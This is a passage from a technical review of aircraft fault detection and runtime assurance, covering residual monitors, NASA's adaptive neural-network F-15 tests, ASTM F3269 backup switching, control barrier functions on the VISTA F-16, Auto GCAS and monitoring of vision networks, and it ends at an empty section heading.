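*g*ₖ = max(0, *g*ₖ₋₁ + *r*ₖ/σ − ν).

The total *g* starts at zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when *g* exceeds a threshold *h*. The allowance ν, usually half the smallest bias worth detecting (in units of σ), lowers *g* toward zero when there is no fault. A second total with the sign of *r*ₖ reversed detects negative biases.

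When nothing is wrong and the noise is Gaussian, a residual has a 0.27% chance of falling more than three standard deviations from its mean. If the noise is also independent from one reading to the next, a monitor that checks one residual 50 times a second against that threshold gives a false alarm about every seven seconds. Since real faults are rare, nearly every alarm would be false.

Requiring ten crossings in a row almost eliminates them, because the chance of ten at once is 0.0027¹⁰. The price is a delay. A four-sigma bias puts each reading outside the limit with probability *p* = 0.841, and the average wait for ten in a row is

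(*p*⁻¹⁰ − 1)/(1 − *p*) ≈ 29 samples,

or about 0.6 seconds. A smaller bias fares much worse, as the table shows. The figures for the cumulative sum are approximate and assume ν = 1 and *h* = 10.

| Test | False alarms | Average time to detect a 4σ bias | Average time to detect a 2σ bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crossing of 3σ | 486 an hour | 0.02 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| Ten crossings in a row | Less than one in 10²⁰ hours | 0.6 seconds | About 650 hours |
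| Cumulative sum | One in several thousand hours | Under 0.1 seconds | 0.2 seconds |

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that noise is independent from one sample to the next. Turbulence and structural vibration disturb many samples in succession. If the noise held each value for half a second, there would still be about 486 crossings an hour, but in about 19 runs of 25. Each run would satisfy the ten-in-a-row rule, so the monitor would give about 19 false alarms an hour instead of practically none.

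An inaccurate model produces a residual that doesn't average zero even when the aircraft has no fault. A constant model error of one sigma raises the number of three-sigma crossings from 486 to about 4,100 an hour. The effect on the cumulative sum test is worse, because the error cancels the allowance ν and the test gives a false alarm every two or three seconds. Designers can improve the model or widen the thresholds during manoeuvres, but wider thresholds also let larger faults go undetected.

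### Oscillating control surfaces on Airbus airliners

Airbus uses a residual test in airline service to detect a control surface that swings back and forth without a command. A faulty electronic component or a mechanical breakage can cause this. Such failures are rare, but they affect the design of the whole airframe, as Keijzer, Engelbrecht and colleagues (2023) explain in *A sliding mode observer approach to oscillatory fault detection in commercial aircraft*. If the computers can't detect an oscillation of a given size in time, the structure has to be strong enough to withstand it. Better detection therefore allows a lighter structure, which saves fuel.

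In a "liquid" failure, the oscillation adds to the normal signal, so the surface still follows commands while it shakes. In a "solid" failure, the oscillation replaces the signal and the computer loses control of the surface. The detector must catch either kind within a set number of oscillations. A limit of three, for instance, allows 3 seconds at 1 hertz but 0.3 seconds at 10 hertz. Faster oscillations matter little because the actuator can't follow them.

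On the A380, the flight control computer predicts where a healthy hydraulic actuator would move the surface. A simplified model gives the speed of the actuator's rod as

*v* = *V*√(Δ*P*/(Δ*P*_ref + *k*_d*V*²/*S*)).

*V* is the speed the command would produce with no load, and Δ*P* is the hydraulic pressure. Δ*P*_ref is the pressure at which an unloaded rod reaches its maximum speed, *S* is the piston area, and *k*_d represents the drag of the standby actuator attached to the same surface. The computer uses this speed to predict the position and subtracts the prediction from the measured position.

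The monitor then filters the residual into frequency bands and counts how often it alternately crosses a positive and a negative threshold. A single jolt adds one crossing and the count later falls back, but an oscillation keeps adding to it. When the count reaches its limit, the computer makes the actuator passive and the standby actuator takes over, so a false alarm leaves the surface without a spare.

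To save computing power, the A380's model treats the pressure and drag as constants and ignores the force of the air on the surface. Airbus tested the detector for several hundred flight hours on four aircraft and found it good enough for the A380's structural limits. But the simplifications limit how small an oscillation it can detect. On one recorded flight, a healthy elevator's residual often exceeded 0.3 degrees while the commands were changing quickly, so a threshold that low would have caused many false alarms. The A350 has a newer certified detector based on nonlinear filtering, which extends the Kalman filter to equations like the one above.

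Keijzer and colleagues, who include an Airbus engineer, compared the A380 method with a research detector on a simulator from Airbus and Stellenbosch University. They ran 200 simulations for each combination of oscillation frequency and amplitude. The two detectors performed similarly below 3 hertz. Above 3 hertz, the A380 method needed oscillations two to three times as large, and it could not reliably detect a failure within a single oscillation at any frequency.

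The research detector calculates an upper and a lower bound on its estimation error. Both bounds must hold for any healthy actuator, so if the lower bound rises above the upper one, no healthy actuator could have produced the measurements. The detector gave no false alarms in 96,000 simulations or in 109 minutes of flight data. The flight data are too short to rule out a rate of one false alarm an hour, so the main support for the detector is a mathematical proof. That proof holds only while the pressure, drag and other uncertain quantities stay within the ranges the detector's designers assumed.

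Airbus engineers have also tried to detect faults without an actuator model. *A Data-Driven Approach to Detect Faults in the Airbus Flight Control System* (Goupil, Urbano and Tourneret, 2016) describes a detector that works from the recorded signals, again with the aim of saving structural weight.

### Estimating what a damaged aircraft can still do

A residual may reveal that a surface has failed without showing how much control remains. To find that out, the computer has to estimate the model again in flight. A simple model of pitch is

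*q̇* = *M*_α α + *M*_q *q* + *M*_δ δ,

where α, *q* and δ are the changes in angle of attack, pitch rate and elevator deflection from steady flight, and *q̇* is the pitch acceleration. The three coefficients *M* give the acceleration that each change produces. The computer records the motion and finds the coefficients that fit it best, usually by least squares.

Suppose each degree of elevator normally produces 2 degrees per second squared of pitch acceleration, and the estimate falls to 1 after damage. The elevator can move 20 degrees in one direction. Before the damage, it needed 2 degrees to hold the aircraft steady, and the remaining 18 could produce 36 degrees per second squared. If it now needs 8 degrees, the remaining 12 can produce only 12 degrees per second squared. The aircraft has lost two-thirds of its available pitch acceleration in that direction, although the elevator's effect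 per degree has only halved.

The computer can determine this only if the elevator moves enough. In the simplest case, the standard error of the estimated *M*_δ is σ_a/√(Σδᵢ²), where σ_a is the noise in the measured acceleration and δᵢ is the deflection at each sample. With noise of 1 degree per second squared, two seconds of 1-degree movements at 50 samples a second give a standard error of 0.1. Movements of 0.1 degrees give a standard error of 1, as large as *M*_δ itself. If a pilot flies a damaged aircraft very gently, the computer may therefore get almost no information about the damage.

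NASA built an estimator of this kind for a modified F-15 fighter. According to Tech Briefs, the estimator used mainly each estimate's variance and the strength of the aircraft's response to identify estimates that a learning neural network could use. Engineers ran it during piloted and automated manoeuvres.

### NASA's F-15 and its adaptive neural networks

That F-15 was the test aircraft for NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System, a project to keep a damaged aircraft controllable. The project began with a network that engineers had trained beforehand on the F-15's aerodynamic data. FlightGlobal reported 15 flights with this network, at speeds from Mach 0.6 to 1.2. SpaceNews described the longer-term aim as software that would compare the aircraft's behaviour with a database of normal behaviour and adjust the controls to compensate for damage.

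In early 2006 NASA flew a network that learned in flight from the aircraft's errors, without first identifying the fault. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe how it worked. A reference model calculated how a healthy aircraft should respond to the pilot's stick, and a conventional controller tried to match that response. The network added a correction whenever a large error remained. It updated its weights 80 times a second by

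Δ*W* = −*G*(*UB* + *L*|*U*|*W*)Δ*t*.

*W* is a weight, *G* the learning speed, *U* the error signal and *B* the input attached to that weight. *L* is a damping term that keeps the weight from growing without limit, and Δ*t* is the time step of 0.0125 seconds.

For the test, the computers froze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. A pitch command then produced half the normal pitching moment and an unwanted roll. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and used the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control), to rate how easily they could hold position.

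| Left stabilator | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 2 | Not reported | 2 | Not reported |
| Frozen at its normal position | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Frozen 2° away | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Frozen 4° away | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The network made the nose respond faster, and in one case it cut the unwanted roll caused by pitch commands by about 30%. But in two of pilot B's three tests, the aircraft developed a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforce each other. The pilots had also adapted, and pilot A's rating with the network off improved from 5 to 3 with practice, which left the network less to improve. Two pilots and a few runs are too few to tell from the ratings whether the network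 helped overall.

The engineers traced the oscillation to a weight that fed roll commands into pitch. The network could have corrected it by changing another weight, but never did. The designers had added dead zones to keep the network from constantly learning from small errors. It ignored any error below 120% of the largest seen in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres. The roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even during the oscillation, which resulted in a missed detection. A smaller dead zone would have risked making the network learn from noise.

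A later version of the system also needed protection from the network, which ran on a single processor. Larson, Burken and colleagues simulated a failure in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* in which the network suddenly commanded a large, sustained movement. A simple limit disconnected the network at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. They replaced the limit with a window that moved slowly with the network's commands. If a command reached the edge of the window, the network stopped learning, and if the command stayed there, the computers returned to conventional control. This held the simulated peak to about 2.3 g. With the largest simulated failures, though, the window sometimes disconnected the network almost as soon as the network engaged.

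### Tracking the network's confidence

NASA researchers also built a tool that estimated how far to rely on the network at each moment. Gupta and Schumann, in *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, placed a 95% interval around its output. Their Bayesian method treats the weights as uncertain quantities instead of fixed numbers. For a network whose output is a weighted sum, *W*ᵀ*B*, the variance of the output is

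*B*ᵀΣ*B* + σ²,

where Σ is the covariance of the weights and σ² is the remaining noise. This has the same form as *S*ₖ in the Kalman filter. With a normal distribution, the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the output.

In a simulated flight without damage, the interval stayed fairly narrow. It widened when a control surface stuck, and in a case close to the limit of stability it became very wide while the output oscillated widely. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues then simulated a failure of the canards, the small surfaces ahead of the wing. The interval widened after the failure and narrowed as the network adapted to later pilot commands.

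A narrow interval means that the weights have settled, but not that the aircraft flies well, so Gupta and colleagues analysed handling separately. After simulated damage and full training of the network, the nose still responded, but more slowly. The natural frequency of the pitch response was 2.02 radians a second, compared with 2.9 for the healthy aircraft, and the delay had grown from 5 to 26 milliseconds. Both studies of the confidence tool used simulations, so neither shows whether the interval would have warned pilot B of the roll oscillation.

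By 2024, researchers had flown a Cessna Citation II, a small passenger jet, with a controller that learned during flight. Certifying such controllers has been harder. *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* (Nguyen, 2018) still listed gaps in how regulators could approve adaptive control, and EASA's Issue 02 guidance excludes components that keep learning in service.

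### Estimating engine health and remaining life

Engines wear over thousands of flights, so maintenance engineers can compare readings from one flight to the next. They want to know how many flights remain before failure and which part is wearing out. Identifying the part is difficult because an engine has fewer independent measurements than health parameters, so several combinations of wear can produce the same readings.

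*An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (Henry, Dogga and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that answers both questions with rules an engineer can read. Its inputs are the averages of 13 sensor readings during cruise. Fuzzy logic lets a reading belong partly to two categories, so a temperature can count as 70% medium and 30% high. Under one rule, a high temperature at the compressor outlet, low pressure in the bypass duct and medium pressure at the burner outlet mean that the high-pressure compressor has lost a little efficiency. When several rules apply in part, the model takes a weighted average of their results.

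The tree estimates the efficiency and flow capacity of each of five components and converts these into a damage index from 0 to 1 for each component. It then combines the indices of the components on each of the engine's two shafts into one value per shaft. At the top, it uses the two shaft values to estimate the remaining life. The tree has 333 rules when duplicates are grouped.

The researchers trained the component damage estimates on the simulator's true health values, then froze them before training the upper levels to predict remaining life. Otherwise, training could have improved the prediction by changing what "compressor damage" meant. The typical error (root mean square) was 8.44 flights on engines with several faults and 11.51 across all kinds of fault. In a separate test, letting the remaining-life training change the damage estimates reduced the average error from 8.07 to 6.78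 flights. Keeping the estimates auditable therefore added about 1.3 flights to the average error, or 2.1 when the researchers compared the same engines one by one.

The rules are easy to inspect, but not every diagnosis is reliable. The researchers tried all 286 combinations of three sensors for each health parameter. They found good evidence for the high-pressure compressor and for the low-pressure turbine's efficiency, and weaker evidence for the high-pressure turbine. No combination could identify wear in the fan or the low-pressure compressor. The researchers did not test whether the tree can distinguish the high-pressure compressor from the high-pressure turbine on the same shaft.

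All the data came from a simulator in which every engine eventually failed, whereas airlines repair or remove engines before they fail. One preparation step also used the first fifth of each engine's life, and nobody would know how long that is while the engine is still in service.

The tree did worst when the researchers left engines with only fan wear out of its training and then tested it on them. The typical error rose to 19.59 flights, and the estimates were too optimistic. This is probably because the engine's controller holds the fan speed steady by changing the fuel flow, which hides the wear in measurements that other faults also affect. The fan's damage index stopped rising partway while the engine continued to age toward failure, which an engineer following the index could at least see.

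## Switching to a trusted backup controller

NASA's moving window around the commands of the F-15's neural network is an example of runtime assurance, in which a monitor limits or replaces an untrusted controller in flight to keep the aircraft safe.

Voting and residuals can reveal a broken sensor or actuator. Runtime assurance also protects against a controller that gives a dangerous command, such as a descent towards a hill, even when the sensors and actuators are working. The monitor therefore has to predict the aircraft's path as well as check its parts for faults.

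### From Simplex to ASTM F3269-21

The idea of switching to a trusted backup controller goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998 and Lui Sha applied to aerospace in 2001 (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, *ASTM F3269*). In a Simplex system, a high-performance controller normally flies the aircraft, and a simpler one, which engineers can verify thoroughly, takes over when the first endangers the aircraft. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which had its own sophisticated control laws and a backup based on the older, well-understood laws of the 747.

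A Simplex backup only has to keep the aircraft safe, not match the main controller, so it can be much simpler. In the Airbus command and monitor pairs, by contrast, two channels calculate the same order and must agree.

ASTM International, a standards organisation, published an aviation standard based on this idea in 2017 and revised it four years later. The current edition, F3269-21, is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM developed it for unmanned aircraft but expects that parts of it may also suit piloted ones. Its term for the untrusted part is the "complex function". This could be a neural network, or an off-the-shelf autopilot whose maker cannot supply the development records that aviation requires. The recovery controller appears in the standard as the "recovery function". Data move through the system as follows:

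1. Sensors and other sources send data to an input manager, which checks them for consistency and passes on only data that the other trusted parts can use.
2. The complex function calculates a command, possibly from data that nobody has checked.
3. The safety monitor examines the aircraft's behaviour, the complex function's behaviour, or both, and selects which controller should be in charge.
4. The switch passes that controller's command, and no other, to the rest of the aircraft.

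The complex function's output goes to the monitor and the switch, and neither should rely on unchecked data. Suppose a neural network fails numerically and outputs "not a number" as its bank angle. In standard computer arithmetic, any test of whether that value exceeds 60 degrees returns false, so a carelessly written monitor would detect no violation. Nagarajan and colleagues report that the working group revising the standard discussed sending the output through the input manager first.

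The trusted parts must meet the development assurance level required for the complex function's job. If that level is A, the input manager, monitor, switch and recovery controller must all meet it, but the neural network does not have to. Developers could then improve the network after certification with less new paperwork, if regulators accept the arrangement.

The saving depends on the trusted parts being simpler than the untrusted one. Cofer (2020) questions whether this is always possible in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*. Checking for a collision with terrain is mostly geometry. Checking a network that interprets camera images is harder, because an ordinary program may not be able to do the same job.

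Cofer's company, Collins Aerospace, avoided this problem in a taxiing demonstration by using other sensors. A network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline, while monitors estimated the same distance using GPS, conventional image processing and inertial sensors. The engineers trained the network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon to provoke errors. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

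The standard also allows the complex function to operate only where a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery controller can deal with it. For example, if the monitor works from 40 to 120 knots and the recovery controller from 60 to 140, the complex function may fly the aircraft only between 60 and 120 knots.

### The last moment to switch

An aircraft can be within all its limits and still be impossible to save. For example, an aircraft 50 metres above the ground and descending at 50 metres a second may have no room left to pull up.

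To describe this exactly, let *C* be the set of states that respect the limits, where a state includes quantities such as height and descent rate. Let φ(*t*, *x*) be the state that the recovery controller would reach after *t* seconds, starting from *x*. The recoverable set is

*R* = {*x* : φ(*t*, *x*) is in *C* for all *t* ≥ 0}.

The recovery controller must take over while the aircraft is still in *R*. A monitor that triggers only when the aircraft leaves *C* is too late, because the aircraft has already exceeded the limit. Sensors, computers and control surfaces take time to respond, so the monitor has to trigger the switch while the aircraft is still some distance inside the boundary of *R*.

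For simple models, engineers can find part of *R* by finding a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function *V*(*x*) that never increases while the recovery controller is flying. If every state with *V*(*x*) ≤ *c* is within the limits, the aircraft can recover from any of them, because *V* can't rise past *c*.

A vertical descent shows how the calculation works. If *v* is the descent rate, τ the reaction time and *a* the deceleration during recovery, the monitor must trigger at a height above the floor of at least

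*z* = *v*τ + *v*²/(2*a*).

Suppose the aircraft descends at 50 m/s, the system reacts in 0.5 seconds and recovery slows the descent at 15 m/s². The aircraft falls 25 metres before recovery starts and about 83 metres while it slows, so the monitor must trigger about 108 metres above the floor. If the reaction takes 1 second, the monitor must trigger at about 133 metres. The table shows what happens when the designer's assumed reaction time is right or wrong.

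| Trigger height | Reaction takes 0.5 seconds | Reaction takes 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| 108 m | Descent stops at the floor | Aircraft crosses the floor at 27 m/s |
| 133 m | Descent stops 25 m above the floor | Descent stops at the floor |

The higher trigger also causes needless interventions. Suppose an alert pilot plans to start pulling up at 120 metres, with the same deceleration of 15 m/s². The aircraft would level off 37 metres above the floor without help. A monitor set to 133 metres would take control before the pilot began to pull up, while one set to 108 metres would not intervene.

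A fixed trigger height would make the problem worse. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, the required height is about 8 metres at a descent rate of 10 m/s and 383 metres at 100 m/s. A fixed height large enough for the faster descent would interrupt nearly every gentle one. The standard therefore allows the trigger to vary with the aircraft's state.

The 2017 edition divided the reaction time into three delays, according to a marked-up comparison of the two editions (ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021)). The first delay comes from the sensors and input manager, the second from the monitor and switch, and the third from starting the recovery controller. Designers have to calculate the total separately for each recovery manoeuvre.

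A milder response can sometimes prevent a needless intervention. In the Collins taxiing system, the monitors could order the aircraft to slow down before ordering it to stop. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, which gives the network time to improve its estimate and may make a full stop on the runway unnecessary.

### Correcting commands with control barrier functions

The main controller has full authority until the switch to the backup and none afterwards. With a control barrier function, a computer instead changes the command only as much as safety requires.

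The designer chooses a function *h*(*x*) that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. If the aircraft moves according to *ẋ* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *u* is the command, then every command must satisfy

∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −γ*h*(*x*).

The left side is the rate at which *h* changes, and γ is a positive constant. The inequality allows *h* to fall quickly far from the edge, where *h* is large, but not to fall at all at the edge. If the inequality always holds, *h* never drops below its starting value times e^(−γ*t*), so an aircraft that starts in the safe set stays there. At each moment, the computer usually finds the command that satisfies the inequality and is closest to the pilot's request.

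For the vertical descent, a suitable function is *h* = *z* − *v*²/(2*a*), the height that would be left after a full recovery. Let *u* be the upward acceleration. The inequality then becomes

*u* ≥ *a*(1 − γ*h*/*v*).

The next table compares this with the switch for an aircraft still descending at 50 m/s. The comparison assumes γ = 1 per second and no delays in the barrier method.

| Height above the floor | Switch triggered at 108 m | Least upward acceleration with the barrier |
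|---|---|---|
| 150 m | No intervention | No correction |
| 133 m | No intervention | Correction begins |
| 120 m | No intervention | 4 m/s² |
| 108 m | Orders the full 15 m/s² | 7.5 m/s² |
| 83 m | Full 15 m/s² takes effect | 15 m/s² |

The barrier acts earlier but more gently. The pilot who planned to pull up at 120 metres would feel a small correction shortly beforehand instead of losing control to the backup controller. A larger γ would make the correction start later and build up faster.

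The hard part is finding *h*, because it has to account for the limits on what the aircraft can do. An inequality that requires an acceleration of 20 m/s² is useless if the wings can provide only 15. For a descent in one dimension, *h* has a short formula, but there is usually no such formula for an aircraft that rolls, pitches and turns.

### Flight tests on the VISTA F-16

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) simulated the recovery in flight, so they did not need a formula. The US Air Force Test Pilot School tested their system, Guardrails, in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for experiments with control software. To the researchers' knowledge, no one had used control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft before. Singletary also heads 3Laws, which develops such safety systems commercially.

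The backup manoeuvre is a level turn through 180 degrees. From the aircraft's current state, Guardrails predicts how that turn would go over the next *T* seconds and calculates

*h*_I(*x*) = min{*h*_b(φ(*T*, *x*)), min *h*(φ(θ, *x*)) for 0 ≤ θ ≤ *T*}.

Here *h* is the margin to the nearest limit, and *h*_b is positive or zero if the turn ends in a state that the designers already know to be safe. If *h*_I is not negative, the aircraft can complete the turn without breaking a limit, so it is in the recoverable set. Guardrails then blends the two commands:

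*u* = (1 − λ)*u*_pilot + λ*u*_backup, with λ = e^(−β max(0, *h*_I)).

The constant β determines how close to the limit the backup begins to dominate. If the pilot commands a roll towards a forbidden area at 40 degrees a second while the backup calls for 10 degrees a second the other way, then with λ at 0.9 the aircraft rolls away at 5 degrees a second. At the edge of the recoverable set, λ reaches 1 and the backup has full control, which guarantees safety in the mathematical model. The blend does not use the barrier inequality because computing the inequality's gradient would take too much computation for a model with eight variables.

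The pilots deliberately tried to break the limits. In the table below, a geofence is a boundary on the map that the aircraft must not cross.

| Limit | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor of 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled back hard on the stick | Commands stayed within the limit; the measured load exceeded it by fractions of a g |
| Altitude of 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling and then descend through the floor | Both limits held, with some bouncing near them |
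| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned parallel to the fence and stayed outside the forbidden area |
| Geofence and altitude floor | Approached both together in a 5-degree descent | The aircraft banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up; the pilot then took over and ended the test |
| Geofence, altitude floor and load factor | Turned towards the fence repeatedly, in one test for 10 minutes | The fence and floor held; the load slightly exceeded its limit |

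All 14 test points met the researchers' criteria for success. Even if they had been a random sample of real flying, the failure rate could still be as high as 19% at 95% confidence. A human flew every test, so the results do not cover the rapid or erratic commands that a neural network might send.

The load factor results are also weak evidence about barrier functions, because Guardrails only clipped the command at 4 g. The aircraft overshot because its real response was more complicated than the model's. The researchers could have left a margin below the limit.

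When the pilot pushed against the altitude floor, λ kept rising and falling, and the aircraft bounced gently as authority passed back and forth. Giving the backup more authority would have reduced the bouncing, but the researchers preferred to leave the pilot some control. Guardrails also became active quite far from the floor, which reflects the same tradeoff between safety margin and needless intervention as in the descent example.

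The model treats the aircraft as a point with zero angle of attack, ignores wind and does not control airspeed. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on angle of attack and pitch. Without these limits, a system could keep an aircraft above an altitude floor while letting it slow towards a stall. A system's limits can also conflict. In one test the aircraft banked to 75 degrees, and a level turn at that angle needs 1/cos 75° = 3.9 g, which leaves almost no room to climb within the 4 g limit.

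### Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has by far the longest operational record of the systems described here. It protects fighter pilots who lose consciousness, become disoriented or concentrate too hard on a target. Ground collision avoidance is the first example in the ASTM standard. The standard allows a human to be the complex function, and in Auto GCAS that human is the pilot.

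Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a system that combines the aircraft's position and performance with a digital terrain map to predict whether a collision is imminent. If so, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g at the last moment. The pilot can override it.

The strong pull lets the system wait longer. In a shallow dive, a 5 g pull gives about 39 m/s² of upward acceleration after subtracting gravity. This stops a 50 m/s descent in about 32 metres, compared with 83 in the earlier example. But the aircraft often has to roll first, and it descends another 50 metres for every second it spends rolling.

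The developers ranked three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Putting collision prevention last makes sense because pilots may switch off a system they can't trust, and fighters fly low and steeply on purpose. The U.S. Air Force adds that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground.

Pilots resisted the system at first because they did not want to give up control and feared nuisance activations, according to the Service to America Medals, an awards programme that honoured the work. The Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in September 2014, and the first save, within weeks, changed many minds. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the system saved two pilots within four months. Two other F-16 pilots died in the same kind of accident in the last two months of 2014.

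In one case, a student pilot lost consciousness during a high-g manoeuvre over Arizona. The system rolled the F-16 upright and began to pull up, and the student came round and pulled harder. The student later visited Edwards Air Force Base in California, where a test squadron had proved the system. According to the base's account of the visit, Major Aaron George and the photographer Judson Brohmer died in 2001 when their jet, which did not have the system, hit the ground.

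The latest count from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014 (AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*). Lockheed Martin counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Neither count is dated, so Lockheed Martin's may include one later save.

Counting saves also takes judgement, because no one can be sure what the pilot would have done. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) describes three activations on F-22 fighters between 2016 and 2021. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works division considers only one definite.

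AFRL attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. Confirming that projection would require a record of the crashes the system failed to prevent, as well as those it prevented.

Neither organisation publishes a nuisance rate, meaning how often the system activates needlessly, with its count of saves. The rate matters because needless activations could easily outnumber saves. Lockheed Martin reports more than 600 equipped F-16s. If 600 aircraft each flew 250 hours a year, one needless activation per 1,000 hours would mean 150 a year, compared with about a dozen saves over several years. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025) evaluates both protection and nuisance for a NASA version for light aircraft. The public record on the F-16 lacks this comparison.

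More aircraft are getting such systems. The F-35 has had Auto GCAS since 2019, and the US Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. On 2 December 2026, Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Israel's defence ministry had signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars for a system that takes control of an F-16 when a crash is imminent.

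### How runtime assurance can fail

A monitor with correct logic can still act too late if its state estimate is wrong. In the descent example, suppose the monitor calculates a descent rate of 45 m/s when the true rate is 50 m/s. It triggers at 90 metres instead of 108, and the aircraft crosses the floor at about 23 m/s. A terrain map that puts the ground 25 metres too low has the same effect as an extra half-second of reaction time. According to Lockheed Martin, Auto GCAS's predictions depend on navigation data and a stored terrain map, so the system is exposed to both kinds of error.

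False data can also trigger an unnecessary recovery, as when the stall protections on the Qantas and Lufthansa aircraft pushed the nose down. The input manager guards against false data mainly by checking independent measurements against a model of how they should behave together, much as the residual tests do. Engineers can also prove that some monitor code is correct, but that code still gives a wrong answer if the altitude it receives is wrong.

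Even when the state estimate is right, there may be no safe recovery. An aircraft in a narrow valley may be unable to out-climb the slope ahead, even at 5 g. NASA's *Improved Ground Collision Avoidance System* adds escape manoeuvres in several directions. If a left turn, a right turn and a climb each have a recoverable set, the aircraft is safe while it remains in at least one of them. The monitor can therefore wait until the aircraft is about to leave the last of these sets, which reduces needless interventions.

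Other recoveries are safe only in certain locations. The German Aerospace Center's ALAADy project, a study of low-flying cargo drones, used a monitor that ends the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area, which keeps it from reaching populated land. Ending the flight over a city could kill people on the ground.

A human can also serve as the recovery controller, as safety pilots have long done in experimental aircraft. But people react slowly. If a pilot needs 5 seconds to understand the problem and take over, the trigger height in the descent example rises from 108 metres to 333 metres.

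The monitor can switch controllers repeatedly if it returns control too soon. Suppose recovery in the descent example starts after 0.2 seconds instead of the expected 0.5. When the descent has slowed to 30 m/s, the aircraft is 45 metres above the floor and no longer meets the condition for a trigger. A monitor that used the same condition to take control and to return it would hand control back to whatever caused the dive, and might have to intervene again almost at once. Designers can prevent this by requiring a larger margin before control returns, or by keeping the recovery controller active for a minimum time. The 2017 edition of the standard treated repeated recoveries in one mission as a possible sign that the complex function was not working properly.

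When an aircraft has several monitors, two correct warnings can require opposite actions. A traffic monitor might signal a descent to avoid another aircraft while a terrain monitor signals a climb. F3269 has the safety monitor make the final choice so that the switch receives a single instruction, but it leaves the designer to set the priorities.

*Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* (Hook and Skoog) describes a NASA drone system that ranks requests from its safety monitors by consequence. Protecting human life comes before saving the aircraft, which can come before the mission. The most serious threat determines the manoeuvre. A second switch keeps the safety monitors working during an emergency such as a forced landing.

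Ranking determines which request is followed, but the chosen manoeuvre may still lead into the other hazard. Guardrails instead checks its backup turn against every limit at once, which works as long as one turn can satisfy them all. Nagarajan and colleagues concluded that choosing among several monitors and several recoveries needed more research.

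## Monitoring neural networks in flight

When no conventional program can check what a neural network finds in a camera image, engineers look for signs of trouble in the input image, the network's output, and the values it calculates in between.

Vision-based landing is the most studied case. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design. One network draws a box around the runway, and the computer crops the image to that box. A second network locates features such as the runway's four corners. The computer then uses ordinary geometry to calculate the camera's position from those features and the runway's real dimensions. The paper also presents a public collection of about 110,000 runway images from simulators and satellite maps. Few real images from landing aircraft are openly available, so most research on these monitors relies on artificial ones.

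### Checking the flight conditions

An operational design domain (ODD) lists the conditions under which a learned component is meant to work. Bougacha and colleagues limited the ODD for their runway images to the approach from 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway, in clear weather. The aircraft must be within 3 degrees of the centreline and on a descent path of between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees. Some limits depend on others. For example, the aircraft may bank by up to 30 degrees when it is more than 4,500 metres away, but by only 10 degrees in the last 2,500 metres.

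An ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position, attitude and surroundings with these limits. Its rules are simple enough for engineers to verify like any other software. But the measurements have to come from other equipment, such as GPS and gyroscopes. The monitor may no longer be able to check whether the aircraft is within the ODD if GPS fails, which is when a camera-based landing system would be most useful.

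*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on real flight images at the German Aerospace Center. The network searches for people on a landing pad so that an air taxi can abandon a landing if someone is in the way. A six-rotor drone stood in for the air taxi and mannequins for the people. The operational design domain allowed heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 m/s and a camera within 10 degrees of vertical.

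The team made twelve flights in October 2022, some of them deliberately outside these limits. They recorded 6,993 images and labelled a random sample of 587 by hand. Across all flights, the network detected 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. Within the ODD, those figures were 87% and 96%.

An ODD monitor can also miss any problem not on its list. Before the last flight, the team covered the lens with three layers of transparent tape. The drone then flew at 40 metres and 5 m/s with the camera pointing straight down. These values were all within limits, but the tape blurred every image.

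### Comparing the image with the training data

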